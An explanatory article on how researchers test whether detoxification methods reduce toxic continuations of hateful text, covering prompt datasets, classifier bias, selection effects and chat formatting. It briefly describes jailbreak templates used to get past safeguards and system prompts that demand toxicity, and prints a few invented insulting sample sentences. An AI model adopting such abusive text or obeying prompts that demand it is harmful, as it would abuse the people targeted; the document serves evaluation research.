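# Evaluating toxicity reduction in language model continuations of hateful text

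## What is tested when a language model continues hateful text?

Language models learn to write from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and they pick up the insults in it. Research on toxicity reduction, also called detoxification, aims to make models write less abuse. To test a method, a researcher usually gives the model a piece of offensive text that someone posted online, lets the model continue it, and has a second program score the new words for toxicity. By this measure, the method works if it lowers the score. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) treat continuation as one of three tasks in the field, along with detecting toxic text and rewriting toxic sentences as neutral ones.

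### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short unit of text: a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next step. For a prompt x and a continuation of k tokens, y₁ to yₖ, the probability of the whole continuation is

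P(y₁ … yₖ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor, so an insult in the prompt can still affect the twentieth new token. Because each token is drawn at random, one prompt can lead to many different continuations, and a single harmless one proves little about the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first train a language model on a large and varied body of data, which produces a base model, and then refine it in post-training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, so it continues half an insult with a likely second half. A chat model is further trained to answer users' messages as an assistant, and it may respond to the same text by objecting or asking what the user wants.

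An open model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, are public. Much of the research on toxicity reduction depends on this access. Steering, for instance, changes the numbers a model computes as it writes, but someone who can use a model only through a company's website can change only the input.

### Toxicity and hate speech

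In this research, toxicity usually means whatever the scoring tool measures. The usual tool is Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes hate speech as communication that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. International human rights law has no universal definition, and the UN's working one leaves out attacks on governments, public officials and religious doctrines, however crude.

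A sentence can be toxic without being hate speech, or the reverse. Swearing at the rain and calling the forecast idiotic garbage is toxic but attacks no group. A calm statement that one ethnic group is by nature less intelligent than another is hate speech, even though it contains no rude words. Classifiers often miss statements of this second kind. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written statements about minorities in which the hate is mostly implicit. The API missed 20.9% of the hateful comments in a dataset of longer comments with explicit hate.

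Perspective API has a separate score for attacks on identity, which is closer to hate speech, but most studies ignore it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and reports that researchers commonly keep only the toxicity score. They then choose a threshold, typically 0.5, and count any text that reaches it as toxic. The score reflects the classifier's confidence, not severity, so a text scored 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one scored 0.6.

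So a test that starts from hateful text will generally measure how rude the continuation is rather than how hateful it is. This difference matters most when an intervention changes the tone of a model's output more than its message.

### The test in five steps

A researcher who wants to know whether steering makes an open model less abusive must first choose prompts. Most studies take them from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a set of about 100,000 half-sentences from the web, published with toxicity scores. A very mild, invented example is "Another family from the next valley has moved into our street, and those people are all". Real prompts are often far cruder.

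The researcher then formats the half-sentence for the model. A base model receives it as is, but a chat model's input usually follows a chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The researcher therefore has to decide where in the template to put the hateful text. If it goes in the user's turn, the model may respond to it as a message instead of completing the sentence.

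In the third step, the researcher generates several continuations of each prompt from the unmodified model and several more with the intervention switched on, keeping everything else the same. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. They used nucleus sampling, drawing each token from the smallest set of likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, which excludes very improbable words. Settings like these have changed little. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, again used the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and again set the threshold at 0.5. Gehman and colleagues were already testing GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in 2020.

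Then the classifier scores each continuation, normally without the prompt, because the prompt's own insults would otherwise raise every score. Suppose the unmodified model ends the sentence about the neighbours with "idiots who ruin every street they live on", and the classifier returns 0.82. The steered model writes "busy unpacking this week" and gets 0.04. (These scores are as invented as the sentence.)

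Finally, the researcher reduces the scores for each version of the model to one number, such as the share of continuations scoring at or above 0.5, and reports the difference. This comparison can mislead. In the neighbours example, if the steered model had written "less capable than us by nature, through no fault of their own", the classifier might have returned 0.3. The sentence would count as a success, though it is arguably the more hateful of the two.

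Some studies add human judges to catch such cases. *CausalDetox* (2026) tests an intervention on selected components inside a model. Its raters see 60 continuations of toxic sentences in random order, without being told which model wrote each one. They are told that language demeaning people for their identity counts as toxic and that some outputs may be subtle. They also grade fluency, since gibberish can score as harmless too.

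### What the models wrote with no prompt

Gehman and colleagues, whose work established this test, first had models write without any offensive text in the prompt, starting from only the marker or character that opens a text. They tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, counting CTRL's web text and Wikipedia settings as separate models, and collected 10,000 short texts from each of the five. To calculate the expected maximum toxicity, they drew a number of these texts at random, noted the highest toxicity score among them, repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the highest scores.

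When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.65 in samples of 100 texts. All five models exceeded 0.5 within 100 unprompted texts, and most exceeded 0.9 within 1,000.

The figure of 0.65 describes the worst text in a hundred, not the typical one. Another result from the same study allows a rough estimate of how often GPT-2 produced toxic text. Among 25 unprompted texts, the chance that at least one scored as toxic was 0.33. If each text independently has a chance q of being toxic, then 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.33, so q is about 0.016, or roughly one text in sixty. A single reader might never notice this, but a service that generated a million such texts a day would produce about 16,000 toxic ones.

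Gehman and colleagues traced the behaviour to the training data. About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus scored as toxic, and CTRL in its Wikipedia setting had a clearly lower expected maximum toxicity than the other models. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. An experiment on GPT-2 itself provides stronger evidence. After further training on toxic web documents, its chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted generations rose from 0.33 to 0.93.

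### Why the prompts are offensive

If only one text in sixty is toxic, a researcher needs many texts to see whether an intervention helps. Toxic prompts elicit toxic text far more often. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic prompts. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 for toxic prompts and 0.51 for non-toxic ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts also led to more toxic text in every model tested, across different architectures and training strategies.

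Chat products show a similar pattern. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared publicly. On every platform, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the conversations, and nearly all of them scored close to zero, so part of the pattern may reflect small differences among harmless chats. On ChatGPT, the ordinary correlation, computed on the scores themselves with one of the two classifiers, was only 0.30. The same correlation could also arise whether models slid into users' tone or users asked for abuse and got it.

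The other argument for using real offensive text is that models receive it in use. In 2020 this argument rested on autocomplete. The Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts* explains that most deployed systems took user input such as half-written sentences, which the dataset was meant to mimic. Most people now use language models as chat assistants, so chat logs are better evidence. Between 6.8% and 9.7% of the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected contained toxic text from the user, depending on the classifier. The higher figure comes from a classifier with a threshold of just 0.1. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT logs, found toxicity in 10.46% of user turns, but 88.51% of the toxic turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual. Hateful input must therefore be much rarer than toxic input overall.

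Users sometimes paste in abuse that they did not write. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) describes a user who gave a model a list of obscene messages and asked it to rate the toxicity of the whole list with a single digit from 0 to 9. That is a sensible request, and companies now use language models for content moderation, which involves reading abuse. But pasted text of any kind appeared in well under 5% of the conversations studied. Hateful prompts are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use, though they make a good stress test.

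Two risks motivate the test. One is that a model turns abusive when nobody asked it to. The standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting hate speech on Twitter less than 24 hours after its release. The other is that a person deliberately uses a model to produce abuse. Schneider and colleagues read 500 highly toxic conversations by hand to find out whether the user or the model had started the abuse. The logs came from a public website in 2023, and most of the models were small and lightly moderated. In most cases the user had demanded or provoked the abuse. The models were rarely toxic without provocation, and the few cases seemed to result from confusing prompts.

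A half-finished hateful sentence falls between these risks. It contains no request, so a model that completes it has in one sense become abusive unasked, but the prompt strongly encourages an abusive tone. A lower toxicity score on such prompts is most relevant to the first risk, where a model reads abuse in the course of its work and should not join in. It offers little assurance against the second risk when the model is open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open weights after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. A person who wants abusive text can download the unmodified model and run it without the steering.

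## How are the hateful inputs chosen, and what does choosing by classifier score do?

How often a model writes something toxic in this test depends as much on the prompts as on the model. The web holds more offensive text than anyone could sort by hand, so researchers usually use a toxicity classifier to help pick prompts. The classifier's errors therefore affect which prompts the test includes.

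### From web pages to half-sentences

To build RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, which contains about 8 million English documents from pages linked in Reddit posts with a popularity score of at least 3. The most common sources are news sites, so much of the text is not forum talk. At least 3% of the documents were linked from communities that Reddit has banned or restricted.

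The researchers split the documents into sentences, dropped very short and very long ones, and scored the rest with Perspective API. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score ranges: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. A simple random sample would have contained little abuse, since only 2.1% of the corpus's documents score as toxic. Finally, they cut each sentence at its middle word. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, became the prompt, and they kept the original second half for comparison. Filters for language and length left 99,016 prompts, of which 21,744 scored as toxic. (Those are the counts as published. Perspective API has changed since, and a rescoring in 2023 moved many prompts across the line.)

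About 50,000 of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, but fewer than 22,000 of the first halves did. So at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, over a third of them, are the openings of toxic sentences. Innocuous text can lead a model to produce abuse, as Gehman and colleagues argue from results such as GPT-2's 48% on non-toxic prompts, but the rate would probably be lower for the openings of ordinary sentences.

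The scores of the two halves are also slightly anti-correlated, at r = −0.08. Gehman and colleagues explain that the toxicity is usually in only one half of a sentence. Their sampling rule strengthens this pattern, as a toy case shows. If each half of a sentence on the web had a 10% chance of containing an insult, whatever the other half contained, the correlation between halves would be zero. Of every 100 sentences, 19 would contain an insult, 18 of them in only one half. Suppose a dataset were then sampled so that 50% of its sentences contained an insult. The second half of a sentence would contain an insult 32% of the time if the first half was clean, but still only 10% of the time if the first half contained one. The correlation would fall to −0.22 purely because of how the sentences were picked. In real sentences the two halves share a writer and a topic, which presumably moves the correlation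 back towards zero.

The −0.08 correlation describes a selected set of human sentences, so it does not mean that toxic prompts fail to lead models to write toxic text. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a larger multilingual dataset built on the same plan, the correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and the toxicity of what base models wrote next was 0.65. The human endings in RealToxicityPrompts are a poor standard of comparison for the same reason. Their toxicity averages 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the prompts, because the researchers deliberately picked toxic sentences and much of the toxicity came at the end.

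### The challenging subset

Some recent studies use only the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues identified 1,225 prompts for which each of the five unmodified models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or higher. When they required the same of the detoxified models they tested, 327 prompts remained. The version in current use has 1,199 prompts. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, use this set to look for the parts of a model's weights that produce toxic text. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, use only this set because unmodified models produce too little toxicity on the rest of the dataset to show a clear improvement.

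Most of these prompts are toxic themselves. The others look harmless but stop at an awkward point, such as an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". At least 10% of the prompts come from unreliable news sites or from banned or restricted Reddit communities.

The five models used to choose this list date from 2018 to 2020, and no prompts have been added since. The list therefore omits prompts that elicit abuse only from newer models. It also omits prompts that elicited abuse from GPT-3 but not from GPT-1, which was trained on books and may not have recognised the reference. Requiring all five models to fail probably favours prompts worded crudely enough to push almost any model towards abuse over prompts that require some knowledge of the world to continue hatefully.

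The subset is also an unfair basis for comparing models. Its prompts were chosen partly because GPT-2 produced toxic continuations of them, which gives a newer model an advantage over GPT-2. Comparing one model with and without an intervention avoids that problem, but only if the researcher takes new measurements of the unmodified model.

### Regression to the mean

Things picked for an extreme result tend to look less extreme when measured again, because luck contributed to the first result. This is called regression to the mean. When researchers pick prompts for their high classifier scores, it can make a useless intervention look very effective.

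Suppose a model writes toxic text 10% of the time for 1,000 prompts and 50% of the time for another 1,000. A researcher samples one continuation per prompt and keeps only the prompts whose continuation was toxic. That leaves about 100 of the milder prompts and 500 of the harsher ones. The toxic fraction for these 600 prompts is 100% in that run because the researcher dropped every prompt with a non-toxic continuation.

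The researcher runs the unchanged model on the same 600 prompts again. The milder prompts yield 10 toxic continuations and the harsher ones 250, so the toxic fraction is 260 out of 600, or 43%.

The general formula is short. Let q be the chance that a prompt draws a toxic continuation, with mean m and variance s² across all the prompts. After selection on a single toxic continuation, the expected toxic fraction on fresh samples is

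E[q²] / E[q] = m + s²/m

In the example, m is 0.3 and s² is 0.04, which gives 0.3 + 0.133 = 0.433. The term s²/m is the real effect of selection, which keeps prompts that are harsher than average. The remaining gap between 43.3% and 100% is due to luck. If every prompt had the same q, selection would have no real effect, but the run used to select the prompts would still show 100%.

Suppose the researcher applies a steering vector that has no effect, finds that 43% of continuations are toxic, and compares this with the 100% in the selecting run. The vector will appear to have reduced toxicity by 57 percentage points. A vector that lowers the toxic fraction to 30% will appear to have reduced it by 70 points, when its true effect is 13.

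To correct for this selection effect, researchers can have the unmodified model continue the same prompts again, with fresh samples but the same settings and scorer, and compare the intervention only with that run. Neither result then includes the chance scores that got prompts selected.

Taking more samples per prompt during selection does not necessarily help. If the researcher in the example drew 25 continuations per prompt and kept every prompt with at least one toxic result, 93% of the milder prompts and nearly all the harsher ones would be kept. The toxic fraction on fresh samples would then be 31%, compared with 30% for the unselected prompts. The challenging subset uses a much stricter rule, which requires a score of 0.9 and failures from five models.

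Fresh runs on the challenging subset still produce many non-toxic continuations. Saglam and Kalogerias sampled three continuations per prompt from an unmodified GPT-2 Large, and 63.9% of the prompts produced at least one that scored above 0.5. The average score was 0.495. Regression to the mean is one reason, but the setup also differed from that of Gehman and colleagues. Saglam and Kalogerias took fewer samples, used a larger GPT-2 and a later version of Perspective API, and set the temperature to 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next word.

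The measured reduction depends heavily on the baseline. With DExperts, an older method that adjusts the model's word choice, 56.2% of the prompts still drew toxic text. That is less than 8 points below the untreated run, but it would have looked like a drop of about 44 points if every prompt in the subset were assumed to provoke toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias reran and rescored all the competing methods instead of copying published figures, because Perspective API changes over time.

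### Comments, documents, chats and forums

Other studies draw on different text, and each source has its own gaps.

Jigsaw has published large collections of online comments that human raters labelled for toxicity, many of them from arguments between Wikipedia editors. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues used a dataset derived from these to make prompts for a steering experiment in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). They shuffled the comments labelled toxic, took the first 100, kept the first half of the words in each and dropped the longest, which left 95 prompts. Human labels avoid some of a classifier's errors, but a yes-or-no label doesn't show how severe a comment is, and it applies to the whole comment, so the insult may be in the discarded second half. With only 95 prompts and one continuation per prompt, a toxic fraction near 50% would have a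 margin of error of about 10 points either way.

PolygloToxicityPrompts is much bigger, with 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages. Jain and colleagues collected over 100 million web documents from the training corpora mC4 and The Pile and scored them with Perspective API. For each language, they sampled 6,250 documents from each of the same four score ranges and cut each document in half. Because they cut whole documents instead of sentences, their prompts average about 400 tokens, long enough to establish a topic and a tone.

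This text again comes from web pages, but a list of banned words had already affected which pages were available. The makers of mC4 removed every page containing a word on the list. In nine languages, Jain and colleagues then found that fewer than 0.01% of 5 million sampled documents were toxic, so they filled the gap with about 70,000 machine-translated prompts. For English, they used a part of The Pile that other researchers had scored with the same list, which made swearing easier to find and helped bring abusive pages into the dataset.

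This complicates comparisons between languages. The models that Jain and colleagues compared wrote highly toxic continuations in Czech but had some of their lowest toxicity scores in Dutch. Both are among the nine languages with translated prompts, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the high scores in Czech. The toxicity scores of the original prompts and their translations correlated at 0.725, so translation preserved much of what the classifier measures. The correlation doesn't show whether translation also preserved the slurs and allusions that native speakers use.

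Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that web documents may not resemble what people type to a chat model. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) raises the same objection to RealToxicityPrompts.

*Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) draws its dataset, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, from a public collection of over a million real conversations between users and 25 language models. The researchers used only the first message of each conversation and the model's reply. They scored the replies with HateBERT, a classifier trained further on messages from controversial Reddit communities, and kept the 6,571 first messages whose replies scored above 0.5. They then had five open models answer these messages and scored the answers with Perspective API for six kinds of toxicity. For each kind, the dataset includes the 1,000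 messages with the highest average ranking. Many messages qualified for more than one kind, so the total is 2,546.

The resulting prompts often contain no hateful text. Many are requests for abuse, and some follow jailbreak templates, which are wordings that users share to get past a model's safeguards. One template accounts for 97 of the prompts. An intervention that blocks this template improves results on all 97 at once, so they amount to far fewer than 97 independent tests. The selection also misses any hateful message that the original model answered politely, even if another model would have answered it with abuse.

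This dataset has the same problem of selecting on failure, because the five models used to rank the prompts are also among the models that Luong and colleagues tested, and Perspective API graded both stages. Some of those five models' high scores must reflect how the prompts were chosen. But the prompts also elicit toxicity from ChatGPT, which was not used in the ranking. It averaged 24.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 5.3 on a comparison set with prompts of similar toxicity. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) uses the dataset to test steering on three chat models. Without steering, measured toxicity was between 0.13 and 0.24, so there was much less to remove than the dataset's name might suggest.

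Forum archives contain hateful text that nobody has selected by classifier score. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected 134.5 million posts made between June 2016 and November 2019 on the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. The archive preserves whole threads, which 4chan deletes within days. Papasavva and colleagues added Perspective scores to the posts but did not filter by them. About 37% of the posts with text scored above 0.5.

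The archive has other limits. Volunteer moderators had apparently removed about 6% of the threads before the researchers could save them. About 27% of posts came with an image that the archive lacks, so a remark that was hateful only alongside its image now looks innocent. A classifier trained on ordinary comments may not recognise the board's slang, which includes antisemitic codes such as three pairs of brackets around a word. The posts also come from one community, preoccupied with American politics in the Trump years, so a method that works on them may not work on abuse from a school group chat or a football forum.

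In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) gave two small chatbots random posts of 5 to 20 words from this archive, chosen without regard to their scores. About 28% of the posts were toxic. BlenderBot's replies were toxic 8.4% of the time, and 62% of those toxic replies followed posts that had scored as non-toxic. The other chatbot, trained on Twitter conversations, gave 38% of its toxic replies to non-toxic posts. The non-toxic posts that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot were often questions, and they tended to concern race, gender or politics. If Si and colleagues had kept only the toxic posts, they would have missed most of BlenderBot's toxic replies. Both chatbots are old and were replying to posts rather than continuing them, so the percentages may not carry over to current models, but any test that uses only high-scoring prompts would miss the toxic outputs that follow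 low-scoring ones.

### What score selection adds and removes

High-scoring prompts contain a lot of swearing. In RealToxicityPrompts, a prompt's toxicity correlates with its profanity at 0.43 and with mentions of minority groups at only 0.10. GPT-2 also tended to swear more after prompts with more swearing. Results on high-scoring prompts therefore depend a lot on whether a method keeps the model from swearing in its continuation, whether or not the original writer was attacking anyone.

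Selecting by score will also include some inoffensive sentences because of their dialect. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity scores rise with the likelihood that a text is in African American English, and they treat this as a bias in the classifier. The correlation is modest, at 0.16 for the prompts.

Choosing by classifier score largely excludes veiled hate from the dataset. Perspective API often scores such hate low, so much of it probably falls in the lowest range, which holds 25,000 sentences drawn from an enormous pool of harmless ones. Any veiled hate sampled from that range counts as non-toxic. The sampling rule raised the share of crude abuse far more than the share of polite contempt. *TriEval* (2026), which describes a testing pipeline with a language model as the judge, draws the same contrast between the obvious harm in RealToxicityPrompts and the subtler statements in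 ToxiGen.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and they affect the results. Prompts scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are practically the same, but one counts as non-toxic and the other as toxic. The results also depend on how many sentences come from each range. If Gehman and colleagues had drawn 40,000 from the lowest range and 10,000 from the highest, instead of 25,000 from each, the same model's average toxicity over all the prompts would probably have been lower. That average is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but it doesn't estimate how often either would produce abuse in use.

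The most serious problem arises when the same classifier selects the prompts and scores the continuations, because its errors then reinforce each other. Suppose it scores a dialect too high. Harmless sentences in that dialect enter the toxic set, the model continues in the same dialect, and the continuations score too high as well. An intervention that makes the model switch to standard English will appear to have reduced toxicity. The classifier may also score veiled hate too low, which leaves it out of the prompts and undetected in the continuations. Comparing the results with a run without the intervention does not solve this, since the same classifier scores that run too.

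In the study by Saglam and Kalogerias, Perspective API helped define the challenging subset, guides their method while the model writes, and provides the main scores. They therefore repeated the evaluation with a second classifier, Detoxify, and their method's output still scored lower for toxicity than its competitors' output at similar fluency. Duan and colleagues also grade with Detoxify, although their prompts were selected using Perspective API.

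A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and only as much as those mistakes differ. Jorgensen and colleagues took their prompts from Jigsaw's comments and graded the continuations with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, so anything the original raters tended to miss could affect both steps. A stronger check would be to draw posts at random from an archive such as the 4chan collection, have people who know the slang label them, and have people grade a sample of the continuations. That costs far more than using a free classifier, so most studies rely on the classifier.

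## What changes when the text is formatted as a conversation?

The text after a hateful comment could come from the same author, a stranger or a polite assistant. The researcher's choice of formatting determines who speaks next, and the toxicity score depends heavily on who that speaker is.

### One comment in three formats

A complete version of the invented comment about the neighbours might read, "Another family from the next valley has moved into our street, and those people are all idiots."

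The researcher cuts the comment off after "all", leaving a half-sentence, and the model predicts how the same author would continue. The author is plainly contemptuous, and the sentence needs a judgment of "those people" to be complete, so an insult is a likely next word.

To make a forum thread, the researcher keeps the whole comment, puts a username in front of it and adds a second username underneath. The model then predicts another person's reply. The insult is already complete, and the second speaker may agree, object, make a joke or change the subject. Some objections would also be toxic, since people who dislike a bigoted comment often insult the person who wrote it. Expected toxicity is probably lower than when the model completes a half-sentence, but it depends on the kind of forum the text resembles.

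In the third format, the comment goes into the user's turn of a chat template, followed by the markers that open the assistant's turn. Developers trained the chat model on many helpful and polite answers after those markers, so it will probably object to the generalisation or ask what happened. Expected toxicity is therefore lowest in this format.

The model's weights are the same in all three cases. Only the prompt x differs, and with it the kind of reply r that the model treats as likely:

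P(toxic | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(toxic | r, x)

Suppose, using invented figures, that in the forum thread the model gives a 30% chance to replies that join in, 20% to replies that attack the commenter and 50% to calm replies. If these are toxic 60%, 80% and 2% of the time, the overall chance of a toxic reply is 35% (0.18 + 0.16 + 0.01). If the chat template changes the chances of the three types to 1%, 1% and 98%, and each type is toxic as often as before, the overall chance falls to about 3%. The model can still write every kind of abuse it could before, and a different prompt could bring it back.

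Conversation markers do not by themselves make a reply polite. In one experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used a chat template to train a base Qwen model on 24,000 pairs of Reddit posts and replies, with replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. A model trained this way produces harassment in the assistant's turn.

### Gopher with and without a conversation

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested both formats on Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, and on five smaller models of the same design, the smallest with 44 million. Without the conversation format, Gopher did not converse. Given the question "What am I thinking?", it produced one continuation that was a diary-like passage about lying awake on a Friday night.

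For the plain test, Rae and colleagues sampled a tenth of RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 continuations per prompt. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and this tendency grew with model size up to about 7 billion parameters, where it levelled off. Without a prompt, toxicity was low at every size. They conclude that larger models are better at matching the toxicity of the prompt. This is to be expected if the model's task is to imitate the author of the half-sentence it is given, because a model that predicts text better also imitates its author better.

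In the dialogue test, each message followed a preamble of about 800 tokens. The preamble introduced an assistant built to be "respectful, polite and inclusive" and gave a sample conversation in which the assistant declined to take political sides and avoided a sexist word association. The user messages were sentences from RealToxicityPrompts that contained a question mark, cut off after the question mark. The test used 500 questions from each of the four score ranges, with 25 sampled replies of up to 100 tokens for each question.

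Toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards, it tended to fall slightly, except on the most toxic prompts. On those, which scored above 0.66, the larger models' replies were about as toxic as the smallest model's, whereas the plain continuations had become more toxic with size.

Besides the change in format, the dialogue test used complete questions instead of half-sentences, and its preamble asked for politeness. Rae and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply take better account of the preamble. A preamble that set up a conversation without mentioning politeness would have helped to separate the effect of the format from the effect of that request. They also compare the formats relative to the smallest model, so readers can see how toxicity changed with model size but not how much lower it was in conversation.

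### Toxic half-sentences sent to chatbots

Si and colleagues sent half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts to three chatbots as if they were messages. Toxic half-sentences drew toxic replies 1.73% of the time from the medium-sized BlenderBot, 5.33% from the large one and 1.10% from DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. For non-toxic half-sentences, no chatbot gave toxic replies more than 0.23% of the time.

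The chatbots' rates of 1% to 5% can't be compared directly with GPT-2's 88% on toxic prompts, because GPT-2 had 25 tries per prompt and each chatbot gave one reply. If all the prompts were equally provocative, 88% would correspond to about 8% per continuation, by the same calculation that put GPT-2's unprompted rate at one text in sixty. Prompts differ, so the true average, which is the fair comparison for the chatbots' rates, must be higher than 8%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the chatbots' use of beam search, which looks for a highly probable reply instead of drawing each word at random, and so tends to avoid unusual wording.

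A model can still be toxic when it replies as the second speaker. When Si and colleagues tested chatbots on whole forum comments, the small BlenderBot replied toxically to about 11% of toxic 4chan posts, and the chatbot trained on Twitter to about 15%. For toxic comments from Reddit's politics forum, the rates were about 7% and 13%. The Twitter chatbot gave toxic replies to toxic messages more often than the small BlenderBot on all five forums tested. It may have learned from ruder conversations, but it is also about eight times larger.

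By 2023, unfinished sentences had become a weak test of ChatGPT's toxicity. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* selected 78 items from RealToxicityPrompts whose continuations had scored above 0.9 for toxicity, and reports that deliberately toxic prompts from earlier studies no longer produced harmful responses. Ordinary requests also produced little toxicity, with only 13 of 52,002 responses to a broad set of instructions scoring above 0.5. Creative writing had the highest average score of seven kinds of task, at 0.036, compared with 0.023 for requests for information and 0.018 for coding.

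Asking for abuse produced much more toxic responses than supplying a half-sentence did. The researchers wrote 20 requests for an insult in a literary style, such as alliteration, and the responses' toxicity averaged 0.478. ChatGPT refused when they asked for an insult aimed at an identifiable group. A chat model can respond to a half-sentence as somebody else's abuse, whereas a request for creative writing gives it a reason to produce abuse itself. The requests in the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity dataset exploit the same difference.

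### When the assistant plays someone else

A model given a chat template does not always write in an assistant's voice, because the user or the operator can ask for another one. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) put about 1,200 toxic half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts into a user message that told the model to complete the text in about 150 words. The hateful text was in the user's turn, but the model still had to continue it in the author's voice. The researchers varied the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, usually by whoever runs the service. Some versions were neutral, some prohibited toxic content and others demanded it.

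The share of replies scoring 0.5 or more varied widely:

| Model | Neutral system prompt | Toxicity prohibited | Toxicity demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 7.3% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.0% | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28.3% | 21.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning before it answers | 38.2% | 17.3% | 80.2% |

Changing only the system prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's toxicity from 21.5% to 63.9%. Several of the hostile system prompts required swear words, so the last column partly measures how well the models follow instructions. But even with a neutral system prompt, the models ranged from 7% to 38%. With the neutral prompt, a steering vector could lower Qwen3 4B Instruct's toxicity by at most 7 percentage points, while the reasoning version has far more toxicity to remove.

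Role-play can also raise toxicity without any instruction to be rude. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same tweets as the real user, in at most 100 characters. In one version the model received only a score for the user's political leaning, and in the other it received the user's name, biography and 30 of their tweets. A reply counted as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.6. By this measure, about 5% of the real users' replies were toxic.

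Every model wrote few toxic replies when given only the user's political leaning. Toxicity rose when the prompt included the user's own tweets, and the two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, exceeded the human level. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model had copied the user's habits exactly, about one reply in 31 would have been more toxic than all 30 tweets. The Google models' ranks peaked sharply at the top. Most of the other models also tended to write replies more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt.

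The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the example tweets, because the prompt also added a name and a biography and dropped the explicit leaning score. Still, the prompt presented the tweets as a demonstration of the user's tone, and a model that follows such an instruction is again predicting what a particular author would write, as it does when it continues a half-sentence. Imitation alone would not explain the exaggeration.

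### The missing comparison

None of these studies changes only the format. The cleanest experiment would give one open chat model the same toxic prompts with and without its chat template and score both sets of outputs the same way. No published toxicity study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this on current open models. The nearest evidence is about harmful requests. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the template made one open model safer and another less safe.

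Comparing base and chat models doesn't isolate the effect of conversation formatting. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* reports expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts of 0.84 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for the chat version. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.86 and 0.66. The paper doesn't specify whether the chat versions received a template. If they did, the drop combines the effects of training and format. If they didn't, the chat models were tested without the format they were trained to use, and their output might be less toxic with it.

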